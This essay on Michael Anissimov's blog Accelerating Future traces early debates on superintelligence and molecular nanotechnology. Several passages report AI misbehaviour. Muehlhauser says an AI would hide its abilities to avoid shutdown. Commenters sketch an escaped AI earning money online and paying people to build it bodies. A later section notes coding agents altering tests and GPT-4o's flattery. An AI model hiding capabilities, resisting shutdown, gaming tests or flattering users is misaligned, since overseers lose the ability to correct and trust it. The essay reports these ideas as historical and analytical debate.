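# Accelerating Future: Michael Anissimov's transhumanist blog and early AI risk talk

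## The blog, its author and the Singularity Institute

Accelerating Future was a blog about superintelligence, nanotechnology and human extinction. Michael Anissimov, a freelance science writer, started it in 2006 and wrote it while he was media director of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit for research on safe artificial intelligence. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Anissimov also covered life extension and intelligence enhancement, but he considered AI the greatest danger ahead. Later he took up neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement that favoured monarchy or corporate-style rule, and the blog ended. Much of it survives only where other people quoted or reposted it, often to disagree with it.

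### The vocabulary

The blog started from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan well beyond their present limits. The aim of going well beyond those limits makes it a distinct position. In *Why we don’t need transhumanism*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010) pointed out that people have used science and technology to improve their condition since the dawn of civilization, so a movement that sought no more than that would be pointless.

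Many people use "Singularity" to mean accelerating technological change in general, but Anissimov used it for one event, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used it the same way, and his essay on the subject described superhuman intellect as "the essence of the Singularity". In a podcast interview, Anissimov advised people to stick to the "original documents". A contributor to Singularity Weblog objected that the idea was not scripture and needed refining.

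Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at almost all kinds of thinking. The supposed route from the first to the second is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes the next easier. The argument for it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, whom Vinge quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it stays docile.

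Good's argument doesn't settle how fast this would happen, since each redesign could take an afternoon or a decade. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days, weeks or months. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and best-known theorist, debated the speed in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which they later collected as a book. They called a hard takeoff "foom".

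Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI built so that its goals stay good for humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. It is much more ambitious than the fine powders and coatings that companies sell as nanotechnology today, and Anissimov treated it as both a great promise and a serious danger.

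### Readers and neighbours

The blog's readership is hard to estimate. A biography of Anissimov from May 2009 put its visits since 2006 at over 5 million. Thirteen months later, the podcaster who goes by Socrates (2010) put them at over 6 million in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*. A later biography claimed over 100,000 unique visitors a month. These are promotional texts of the kind a speaker or guest gives a host, and nobody seems to have published an independent count. The first two figures aren't independent of each other either, since the 2010 text repeats whole passages of the 2009 one almost word for word and updates the number.

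The figures are at least consistent with each other. Five million visits by May 2009 works out at 120,000 a month or more. The rise from 5 to 6 million suggests about 75,000 a month after that, but both totals are given as "over" a round number, so the actual rate could be quite different. Visits also overstate the number of readers, since someone who came back every day would count thirty times a month. The blog probably had tens of thousands of regular or passing readers, a large audience for one person writing about existential risk.

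Sources also differ on Anissimov's role in the Immortality Institute, a life-extension group. The 2009 biography calls him its founder, while Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Michael Anissimov* introduces him as "a director" of it, though both could be true.

Other bloggers noticed Anissimov. David Wood (2008) called the site "a great watering hole" in *Accelerating Future*, a post on his technology blog dw2, and picked out three pieces. In one, Anissimov defended molecular nanotechnology step by step against Richard Jones, who had written a sceptical assessment for a special report on the Singularity by the engineering body IEEE. In another, he gently told off careless advocates of the Singularity, and the third was an introductory list of technologies that might enhance human life. George Dvorsky, a Canadian bioethicist who had met Anissimov at a transhumanist conference at Yale in 2003,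 hosted him as a guest writer on the blog Sentient Developments in June 2009.

Although Anissimov thought smarter-than-human AI would be the most important event in history, he was mildly sceptical of the World Future Society's forecast of "human-level AI" by 2025, which he thought too early. Nanodot, the blog of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, discussed his post and replied that the answer depends on what one means by human-level.

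Anissimov's most persistent readers may have been his opponents. The New Atlantis, an American journal whose bloggers criticized transhumanism, tagged fifteen posts with his name, including *There Is No ‘Undo’ Button for the Singularity*.

The blog has few known connections to the two sites where Yudkowsky did most of his writing. Overcoming Bias hosted the 2008 debate on hard takeoff, one of Anissimov's main interests, but is not known to have linked to Accelerating Future. LessWrong, the community site for Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, had an entry on Anissimov. *Michael Anissimov*, by Halfwitz, Grognor and colleagues, began as a stub containing a single link, to Accelerating Future, according to its edit history.

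Anissimov also criticised other transhumanists, including at length in October 2010. The original post has not been found, so this account relies on Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*. Anissimov had read an opinion piece by a very optimistic fellow transhumanist and lost patience with people who swallow supplements and wait for technology to make them immortal. He advised them to work out, go for a run or a hike, and sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival) if they liked. He argued that relying on technology to solve every problem was unrealistic until nanotechnology could rework the body at the molecular level.

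That last condition limited the rebuke, since Anissimov told people to stop waiting but did not reject what they were waiting for. Weird Things, a blog that regularly criticized the Singularity crowd, liked the advice but rejected the condition, arguing that physics and the cost of making trillions of such machines were obstacles. It added that the post was Anissimov's opinion, not an Institute position paper. On another occasion, Anissimov accepted a point from opponents. He conceded a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and, as The New Atlantis noted with some satisfaction, credited its bloggers with prompting the thought.

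### The media director

Anissimov's job at the Institute was separate from his blog, though the subjects overlapped. The Institute's main public event was the Singularity Summit, an annual two-day conference with about 25 speakers and, by the Institute's own count, regularly more than 800 attendees. Many of the speakers had no stake in the Institute's views. In 2010 they ranged from the stage magician and sceptic James Randi to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind.

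Accounts of Anissimov's part in the Summit differ. A promotional biography credits him with co-creating the concept in 2005. The LessWrong entry *Michael Anissimov*, by Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity, lists him as a co-organiser from 2009 to 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute's own account, credits the Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel with founding the event in 2006, and doesn't mention Anissimov. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since he could have helped think up the conference in 2005 and joined the organisers in 2009, after others had founded it. But both claims for Anissimov seem to come from him or his promoters. The biography is publicity, and the LessWrong entry's edit history suggests that he wrote the sentence about 2009 to 2012 himself. The claim that he co-organised the event is the safer one, because it is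 modest and other editors let it stand.

His press work is just as hard to measure. According to the biographies, he spoke informally with reporters from *The New York Times*, *New Scientist*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian*, and briefed representatives of the US Navy. One biography lists outlets that covered the Institute during his tenure, including *GQ*, *Popular Science*, NPR and *TIME*, but he did not necessarily arrange that coverage. For the 2009 Summit, held in New York that October, the Singularity Institute (2009) gave reporters the phone number of its president, Michael Vassar.

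The reporters who did cover the subject tended to write about it in apocalyptic terms. In January 2011 Martin Kaste reported on it for NPR, the American public radio network, under the headline "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?" The phrase comes from Good, who meant that people would not need to invent anything more, but as a headline with a question mark it sounds like a threat. TIME's article the same year was more cheerful. It listed several possibilities (people might merge with computers, live much longer or upload their minds) and ended with annihilation as one more "maybe". It also described the Singularity as no more science fiction than a weather forecast.

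Kaste returned to the topic fourteen years later, when AI companies had products in daily use and the people giving the warnings were nicknamed "doomers". *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025) featured Nate Soares, president of the same institute under its new name, who thinks time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. The fear and the religious vocabulary around it had barely changed since 2011. Critics had been using terms like "nerd rapture" against Anissimov's circle all along.

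In his own appearances Anissimov mostly explained and promoted. On the June 2010 podcast he told Socrates that the Singularity was the biggest challenge facing humanity, talked about his involvement in the Institute and advertised that August's Summit in San Francisco. In September 2011 he was the interviewer. MIRI (2011) published his long interview with Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher it had hired two weeks earlier. Anissimov began with questions a newcomer would ask, such as why people couldn't just "pull the plug" on a dangerous AI. Muehlhauser answered that a clever enough machine would hide its abilities to avoid being switched off, and that rival teams would be only months or a few years behind anyway, so there would always be another AI to shut down.

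Anissimov also asked how Friendly AI differed from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Muehlhauser said that the laws are constraints, and that a machine vastly more intelligent than people would find a way around any constraint, so it has to want what people want. He said the hard part is stating what that is. For example, an AI with the goal of maximising pleasure might turn most of the Earth into computing machinery, kill everyone in the process, and fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat the single most pleasant experience possible. The interview then covered decision theory, metaethics, hiring and fundraising, including the $250,000 that the Institute had just raised over the summer.

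Anissimov also used the blog to raise money. In June 2011 he asked readers to support the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network, whose members swapped career advice so that they could earn more and give more away. The original appeal has not surfaced, but The New Atlantis quoted it. Readers could join "an elite group of far-sighted individuals" by giving at least 5% of their income, or, if they wished "to make their lives actually mean something", find a job through the network. The comments were harsh, and one compared him to Harold Camping, the radio preacher who had predicted that the world would end that May. The New Atlantis was kinder, saying that people might as well back their beliefs with money, but its goodwill ended the next day, when Anissimov attacked the novelist Charles Stross.

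The LessWrong post *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* reproduced the network's front page, which gave the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Lifeboat Foundation as examples of where the money might go. Anissimov worked for the Singularity Institute, and his biographies also listed him as Lifeboat's North American fundraising director. Readers of the post had doubts about Lifeboat in particular. One asked what it did apart from collecting names for its "endless" advisory boards.

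The Institute was small. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, asked the Institute's staff to list all their activities and costs. Expenses were about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The Summit made a slight profit. The staff listed four full-time employees, paid $36,000 to $80,000 each, and a visiting fellows programme that cost about $15,000 a month. Salaries and the fellows programme together come to roughly $400,000 a year, which leaves about $100,000 for everything else.

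The staff sorted their work into four kinds. They were laying the theoretical groundwork for Friendly AI, and they were trying to get published to raise their standing with academics. Vassar wanted to organise good thinkers on problems outside AI. The fourth kind was "evangelism", which meant getting more people interested and so preparing the ground for a team that might one day build a Friendly AI. Since outreach was an official aim, one would expect Karnofsky's notes to mention Anissimov, the media director, but neither he nor his blog appears in them. The notes are rough, and Anissimov may have worked part-time or on contract. Still, the staff mentioned individual conference papers, so they probably did not think of Accelerating Future as an Institute project.

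Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but the publicity did not convince him. He observed that many impressive people had spoken at the Summit but few of them explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. In response, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had found none.

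Nobody in these exchanges credits Accelerating Future with bringing in a donor or recruit, or with changing anyone's mind. Muehlhauser, the one new researcher whose path is on record, came to the Institute's attention by earning over 10,000 points very quickly on LessWrong. The blog may well have led people to the Institute without any record of it, since readers rarely say which website first interested them in a subject. The most concrete evidence of its use is in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's technical report for the Institute, which links to Anissimov's site for a copy of Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

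## The blog's case on superintelligence, nanotechnology and extinction

### The narrow definition

Anissimov made the Singularity easier to defend by attaching fewer claims to the word. He did this most clearly in a 2008 comment under *Nanotechnology and the singularitarians*, a post on the website of Richard Jones, a British physicist who had criticised the movement. He wrote that a "Singularitarian" was someone who encourages the pursuit of smarter-than-human intelligence, "Nothing less, nothing more." He took this definition from Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000 and asked Jones to consider how innocuous it was. He complained that Kurzweil had "hijacked" the word in a 2005 bestseller and attached it to complicated and occasionally doubtful claims.

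Yudkowsky had sorted the competing meanings of "Singularity" into three schools in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which then had a different name. The accelerating change school holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the coming decades will bring more change than people expect from past experience. A stronger version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which people can use to make forecasts. The event horizon school holds that nobody can predict what happens once minds smarter than ours exist, because we can't foresee what they will do. The intelligence explosion school relies on Good's feedback loop of self-improving machines. LessWrong's entry on the Singularity links accelerating change with Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge and the intelligence explosion with Good.

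Anissimov's definition keeps only the smarter-than-human mind, which the event horizon and the intelligence explosion both require. Someone can accept it without believing in exponential curves, a date in the 2040s, or a future that nobody can predict. This makes it hard to attack, because a critic who showed that Kurzweil's curves are wrong would still have to argue that nobody will ever build such a mind or that it wouldn't matter much if they did.

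Jones was unimpressed. He had started with Kurzweil because most readers got their ideas from him, and he saw no reason to search blogs and email lists for a more careful version. Anissimov himself estimated the narrower group at perhaps a thousand people. Jones was right about whom a magazine article should answer, but that doesn't affect whether the narrow claim is true.

The definition is also less innocuous than it looks, since Anissimov held strong views on matters it leaves open, such as how much a smarter mind could do. In early 2009 he wrote a post on the three schools, which is known only through a reader's response, *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009). By this reader's account, Anissimov judged all technological progress by how much closer it brought superintelligent AI, because that AI would then take over the work of invention. The reader thought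 this overrated pure thought. Einstein may have reached relativity mostly by thinking, but Darwin needed a great deal of observation and Faraday had to tinker with equipment. (The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar complaint.)

The same reader wrote that Anissimov described himself as a technological determinist, although Anissimov had told Jones the year before that he had no such tendency. He may not have changed his mind, since Jones meant the belief that technology must follow a fixed path, while the reader meant the belief that it drives social change.

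### The January 2011 post

The best-known statement of the blog's case for danger is a January 2011 post, "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity". The original has not been found, so the argument has to be pieced together from the longest quotations, which are in Munkittrick's (2011) rebuttal, *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, and the comments below it.

Anissimov began by arguing that moral ideas such as fairness and decency seem obvious to people but are extremely complex, and that minds in general would not find them intuitive. Human preferences, he wrote, "are not a magical mist" that can make any kind of mind respect us. People take each other's preferences into account because they happen to be made that way. He argued that an AI would do so only if someone did the hard work of building that concern in, however intelligent the AI was.

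He then wrote that such a machine could copy itself onto any available computer, work around the clock, improve its own design and run automated experiments far faster than human scientists. It could also develop self-reproducing technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology, artificial flowers that photosynthesise, and machines that take carbon from the air to build robots.

People survive only in narrow conditions. If an AI altered the atmosphere, or if surface temperatures changed by more than a few dozen degrees, "we would be toast". Artificial organisms might also outcompete natural life and destroy the biosphere that people depend on. An AI could do any of this without hating anyone if it had a use for the planet and no reason to care who lived there.

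The passages that Munkittrick quoted don't explain why an AI would take on anything so large. A commenter quoted the missing step, Anissimov's claim that certain "basic AI drives" would emerge in advanced AIs almost regardless of their initial programming. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Another commenter, Aleksei, used gorillas as an analogy, saying that people don't trade with them and take their habitat when they have a better use for it.

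The argument is strong because it holds whatever goal the AI has, but it assumes that the AI becomes far more capable than people. Anissimov thought people resisted that idea out of vanity. That April, he told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel more bluntly in an interview that humans were "among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization". In *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*, a discussion of the interview on LessWrong, one reader asked how he could know that from a single example. Another answered that *Homo erectus* and several other human species had never launched a civilization, which suggests that ours was barely smart enough to do so. The first reader pointed out that Neanderthals complicate this answer, since their brains were at least as large as ours. Even if Anissimov's claim is right, it shows only that an intelligence greater than ours is possible,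 not how much greater it could be.

### Acting outside the computer

Kyle Munkittrick had a master's degree in bioethics and worked as a program director at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. He noticed that his disbelief grew whenever he read about an AGI doing something. For example, he questioned how exactly it would remove the atmosphere.

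Munkittrick's full article, in Discover, used the example of Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films. He argued that Skynet is dangerous only because people connect it to nuclear weapons and an army of robots on its first day, and that it would have been stuck on a closed network. If it launched the missiles, it would destroy the infrastructure that powered it. He thought it preposterous that an AI would trick the scientists who built it into letting it out. Even if it did, it would need an economy that ran without human labour. In the comments he added that people mine the ore, drive the vehicles and maintain the power stations, and can disconnect the stations from the grid.

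Aleksei gave the best reply. He argued that an AI loose on the internet could earn money through computer work, as he did, and pay people to do physical work. Some of them might eventually build it robot bodies without knowing whom they worked for. Other commenters pointed out that an AI could do enormous harm without bodies. They noted that cities depend on computers for their food supply, and that in 2010 trading programs had helped send the American stock market down hundreds of points within minutes.

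Munkittrick had already narrowed his claim before Aleksei brought up money. He said that Anissimov's argument assumed a hard takeoff, which he considered practically impossible, but that a heavily automated world might be dangerous much later. Aleksei answered that an AI with the wrong goals is a threat if it can reach a dominant position at all, whether that takes days or years. He was right about the logic, though a slow rise would give people more chances to notice and intervene.

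Anissimov developed the point about money in "Threshold Leaps in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in a 2014 essay collection on machine minds. He worked through figures for a scenario in which AIs sell their labour over the internet and spend the income on better software and hardware. This partly answers another of Munkittrick's commenters, who had objected that an AI could design faster processors but would still need someone to make and install them. An AI with money can buy the hardware that factories already produce, but only as fast as they produce it, and only if somebody lets it keep what it earns.

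Munkittrick's idea of a closed network has held up poorly. One of his commenters doubted that anyone would try to contain a developing AGI, because people would want results as soon as possible. Companies now routinely give AI systems internet access and let them run programs. They also sell the systems' work and spend much of the income on more computing hardware. This is close to the loop in Anissimov's chapter, except that people own the business and decide what to buy.

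### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel accepted much more of the case than Munkittrick did. He was chairman of the AI company Novamente, had founded a series of conferences on AGI, and wanted to build an AGI himself. In October 2010 he gave the name "Scary Idea" to the Institute's view that building an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. He agreed that human-level AI might well lead to an intelligence explosion, and he thought it almost obvious that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. But he did not accept that building an AGI without proof of its safety would very probably cause extinction.

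He thought the Institute reasoned as if the first AGI would be picked at random from all possible minds. In his view, real developers would choose a design with some care and teach the system among people, so the odds for a random mind were a poor guide to what they would build. He also expected researchers to learn about safety by building and studying early AGIs, because he doubted that anyone could work out the theory in advance. This expectation has held up fairly well, since much of what people know about how AI systems misbehave comes from testing real ones, but the approach works only as long as people survive the failures.

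The disagreement came up again in the April 2011 interview. Goertzel had proposed a "nanny AI", a machine somewhat smarter than people that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. Anissimov challenged Goertzel's confidence that he could design one that worked, and a LessWrong reader thought the challenge fair. The reader also credited Goertzel with observing that a nanny would probably require less understanding than a full Friendly AI, whose goals would have to stay stable while it rewrote itself. Anissimov also asked whether Goertzel would rather base an AI on Hitler or on Gandhi. The reader found this too mild, since even Hitler was human and the worst machine might have nothing human about it. Anissimov's own January post supports that objection.

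Goertzel and the Institute always had similar aims. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* by listing their agreements, including that involuntary death is bad and avoidable with the right technology, and that humanity is on a risky course. The practical stakes of the dispute were clearer by 2015, when *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) challenged the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers. Such restrictions are a modest precaution if the Scary Idea is right, but if Goertzel is right, they stop the people most likely to find out how to make AI safe.

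### Where an AI gets its motives

Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher who had also studied cognitive psychology for decades, raised a different objection in a comment on Munkittrick's article. He thought Anissimov had skipped the only question that mattered, which was what motives the AI would have and how it would get them. Loosemore wrote that designers choose an AI's motives when they design it, rather than discovering them afterward, and that only a very careless designer would choose a random or unstable set. He flatly denied that the "basic AI drives" would appear in the kinds of system he was working on.

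Aleksei thought the two men mostly agreed, since both said that a superhuman AI must have the right motives and differed only on how hard it would be to provide them. But that difference matters a great deal, because Anissimov's scenario requires gross negligence if motives are a design choice like any other, while even careful people could cause it if motives are hard to specify or check.

Another commenter, Gynn, expected the market to solve the problem, because nobody would buy an AI with no moral sense. Aleksei replied that plenty of people are pleasant when it suits them.

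Anissimov expected that someone would have to program the complexity of human morality into a machine, and the evidence since then has gone partly against him. Large language models learn much of that morality from human writing. A current model can explain why a contract is unfair or a joke is cruel, though no programmer wrote out the rules for fairness or cruelty. His point about concern for people holds up better, because a machine can learn what people value and still not act on it. Human writing is also full of lying, cheating and blackmail, and a model can learn those as well. Companies therefore train their models further to make them behave, with mixed results.

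AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks. A coding agent may, for example, alter the tests so that faulty code passes. Further training can make this rarer, so developers have influence over how their systems behave, as Loosemore would have expected. But presumably no developer wanted a model that cheats in the first place.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, is harder to reconcile with Loosemore's view. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It had not chosen the flattery but discovered it after building the model, which Loosemore said would not happen. The company did learn from studying a real system, much as Goertzel hoped developers would,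 but only after releasing it to the public. These examples show that developers can choose good motives for a system and still not get them. They don't show that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, since flattery and cheating are far less extreme than removing the atmosphere.

### Ten technologies and selective development

Anissimov was hopeful about much more than AI. In 2007 he ranked the top ten transhumanist technologies, and Dvorsky copied the ranking onto his own blog in *Anissimov: Top 10 Transhumanist Technologies* (2007). AGI came first, followed by mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), megascale engineering, molecular manufacturing and self-replicating robots. The bottom five were cybernetics, space colonization, gene therapy with RNA interference (a way to silence genes), virtual reality and cryonics. Dvorsky thought neural interfaces belonged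 on the list too.

Dvorsky's copy gives the ranking but not the reasons for it. The top five technologies were all speculative in 2007, and the ones people could already try, such as virtual reality and cryonics, were at the bottom. Anissimov seems to have ranked them by how much they could eventually change the world, with little regard for how soon they might arrive.

Several of them also frightened him. His view of the dangers was close to that of Bill Joy, the computer scientist who wrote "Why the future doesn't need us" for *Wired* in 2000. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. Anissimov considered this infeasible, likely in part because, as a commenter on Munkittrick's article argued, a ban would drive the work underground and nobody can police every home and laboratory on Earth.

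Anissimov instead proposed selective development, in which people would speed up the helpful technologies, above all intelligence enhancement and Friendly AI, and then use the extra intelligence to deal with the risks from the others. This plan doesn't need everyone's consent, since a few well-funded groups could start on it alone. But research that helps someone build a Friendly AI may also help a less careful group build an unfriendly one sooner, so the plan works only if the safety research stays ahead.

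### The dispute with Richard Jones

Molecular nanotechnology was fourth on the 2007 list. Anissimov defended it at length in 2008, after Jones attacked it in "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", an article for the June issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes the article's main arguments. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea, and its supporters reasoned that cells already contain tiny machines made of soft materials, so engineers should be able to build much better ones from a stiff material like diamond.

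Jones answered that they had forgotten the conditions in which cells work. At that scale water behaves like thick molasses. Its molecules constantly bombard everything, so parts bend and stretch at random (Brownian motion). Nearby surfaces tend to stick together because of the van der Waals force, an attraction between molecules. Proteins would cling to a diamond robot and clog its gears. Rigid machines might work only in a vacuum at low temperatures, he wrote, in which case their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

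The magazine went further on its contents page, saying that such robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute pointed out that Jones never claimed this, and he had written in his book *Soft Machines* that he did not believe it.

In *Reactions to “Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture”*, Jones said that the longest response had come from Accelerating Future and deserved a considered answer. Anissimov's post is known mainly from the passages Jones quoted in that answer. Anissimov argued that biology proves nanoscale devices are possible in principle, since molecular machines already move around the body. He said that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* had already accounted for the physical problems. He also argued that the vacuum and cold the devices needed would be affordable if nanotechnology could make the pumps and refrigerators for the cost of their raw materials and run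 them on cheap solar power.

Jones replied that biology shows only that biological machines work. They use the random motion and stickiness that a rigid machine would have to overcome, so they are poor evidence that diamond gears would work. He also thought Anissimov had misunderstood the economics. Most of the cost of advanced manufacturing is in developing the equipment, and in the chip industry that cost keeps rising. Anissimov answered that chip-making equipment can't reproduce itself, while the machines he had in mind could. Self-replication would change the economics, but Anissimov was assuming that such machines were feasible, which was the point in dispute.

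Anissimov then weakened his claim, saying that both kinds of nanotechnology might be possible and that nobody knew enough to judge. When he wrote that he felt the mechanical kind was "probably possible", Jones asked why a feeling should count as an argument. The exchange doesn't support Wood's claim that Anissimov refuted Jones step by step.

Specialists had better answers. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) wrote that a nanorobot's gears would sit inside sealed housings, where proteins could not reach them, and that experiments had shown certain mismatched surfaces sliding over each other with hardly any friction. They also saw nothing odd in building a robot in a vacuum and using it in the body, since factories often make things under conditions quite unlike those of use. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*,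 a LessWrong commenter pointed out that scanning microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that random motion doesn't rule out precision. But a microscope is a large, steady instrument with a tiny tip, and a robot adrift in the bloodstream would have nothing to hold it still.

Freitas and Merkle described these problems as research challenges and said that intense research on diamond nanomachines was only just beginning. That research doesn't seem to have got far. In a later Foresight Institute interview, *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones revisited the technical challenges he had set out in 2005. New design software had brought some progress on three of them, but that work seemed to have stopped around 2008.

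Jones returned to the subject in *The slow road to digital matter*, about twenty years after Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil had expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025, and Jones found it still largely unrealised. Jones has an obvious stake in this verdict, but nobody has built the diamond robots that would refute it. The approaches that did advance were closer to biology. Chemists have made molecular motors, researchers can build designed structures out of DNA, and the particles that carry the messenger RNA in Covid vaccines assemble themselves.

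The failure of nanotechnology so far weakens the January 2011 argument but does not refute it. Anissimov had told Jones that nanotechnology and runaway intelligence were entirely distinct, and his post gave the AI other tools, including ordinary robots. Without nanotechnology, an AI would probably need factories, supply chains and human help for longer, which supports part of Munkittrick's objection. Many people in Silicon Valley now expect AGI to solve nanotechnology along with everything else. Jones thinks that might be plausible if politics alone had held the field back, but he doubts that AI will help much if the designers took the wrong lessons from biology.

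## The disputes with Stross, Knapp, Kelly and Rubin

Jones questioned only one of the tools a superintelligence might use. Other critics doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence, or that it could change the world as fast as Anissimov expected. A few questioned whether his circle had the right to try.

### Machine and human intelligence

Charles Stross had written *Accelerando*, a well-known novel about the Singularity, but he didn't believe in it, or at least not enough to plan around it, though readers often assumed he did. In *The 21st century* (2009), a set of questions and answers about the decades ahead, his advice on the Singularity was "Forget it." He called it the rapture of the nerds and expected it to pass 99.999% of humanity by. He also recommended reversing Pascal's Wager, which holds that people should live as if God exists because they stand to gain so much if it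 is true. Stross argued that people should plan as if the Singularity won't happen, because anyone who waits for AIs to fix rising seas and oil shortages will be in serious trouble if none arrive.

Anissimov replied in March 2009 in a post that survives in the passages quoted by Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross*. He called the Singularity very likely for any intelligent species that lasts long enough to enhance its own intelligence, since intelligence can be engineered and early versions of the technology already exist. Even if no mind could be qualitatively smarter than ours, he wrote, people could copy minds as software or link brains through computers, which alone would multiply human abilities a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He added that *Accelerando* "sucked", a remark one reader called cheap and small-minded.

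Stross and Anissimov then argued in the comments. Stross said that an engineer can't design a machine around a part that isn't on the drawing board. He said he would like to live forever but wasn't going to base his life on it, and that he didn't know whether a Singularity would be good for humanity. Anissimov answered that people can work for a goal without counting on it, that many Singularitarians thought a successful Singularity might never come, and that if some of the engineering was missing, people should do more of it.

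Anissimov and Stross agreed more than their insults suggest, since neither wanted anyone to sit and wait for rescue. But Stross's reversed wager is good advice only if the AI is helpful. If it is dangerous, people who assume that it isn't coming won't prepare for it.

Stross gave his reasons more fully in June 2011, in *Three arguments against the singularity*. He said he couldn't prove a hard takeoff impossible but thought it unlikely. He argued that superintelligence would first require an AI equal to a human, and he doubted that anyone would build one. In his view, human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. A machine's owner would have no use for much of that inheritance and would leave out the sleep, the laziness, the emotional instability and any motives of the machine's own. For example, Stross did not want a self-driving car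 to argue with him about where to go.

Stross also described a design, borrowed from the novelist Karl Schroeder, in which an AI's sense of self is centred on the person it serves, so that it perceives that person's needs as its own. He thought such an AI was no more likely to rebuild itself with new goals than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away. He predicted ever more attentive machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". In his other two arguments, he expected mind uploading to start a holy war and thought nobody could test the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

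Anissimov's rebuttal also survives only in quotations. According to Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011) and the posts collected with it, he called the argument novel and said Stross must be almost the only non-religious thinker who believed human-level AI was impossible. In 2008 he had searched for academic arguments for that view and found little beyond Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* and some replies to Kurzweil. He thought the view appealed mainly to Romantics and people who reject materialism.

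This did not answer Stross, who had said "unlikely" and whose main reason was that people wouldn't want such a machine. Anissimov also tended to sort critics by religion. The New Atlantis had complained about an earlier post in which he approvingly quoted a claim that all the prominent opponents of transhumanism were religious. It pointed out that calling an argument religious does not refute it.

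Anissimov answered Stross's actual point better when he wrote that his side did want AIs that would try to raise themselves to a higher level, and would build them whether Stross liked it or not. A reader of Stross's essay likewise claimed to know half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-interested AI tomorrow if they could. Stross's argument depended on nearly everyone not wanting to build such an AI, so one capable group that wanted to would be enough to prove him wrong.

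Robin Hanson, himself a sceptic about sudden takeoffs, thought the essay barely touched the subject. In *Stross on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he called it "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Most thoughtful believers would agree that designers would try to make an AI helpful and leave out human failings, but that doesn't settle when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, or whether the gains will stay in one place or spread through the economy. Stross more or less conceded this in a comment quoted under Hanson's post. He was not convinced that the Singularity wouldn't happen, but he was "deathly tired" of its cheerleaders.

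Alex Knapp, who wrote about technology for *Forbes*, took Stross's side on 23 June 2011. Anissimov had suggested that engineers could work around the unknown parts of human thought, an idea Knapp dismissed as "magical thinking". Knapp argued that nobody could say what a workaround would involve, because the difference between human and machine intelligence could not yet be measured. He pointed to apes, dolphins, octopuses and parrots, which can all reason to some degree but in ways that differ in kind from ours. He also expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, to run out in about fifteen years. He guessed that human-level AI would take centuries.

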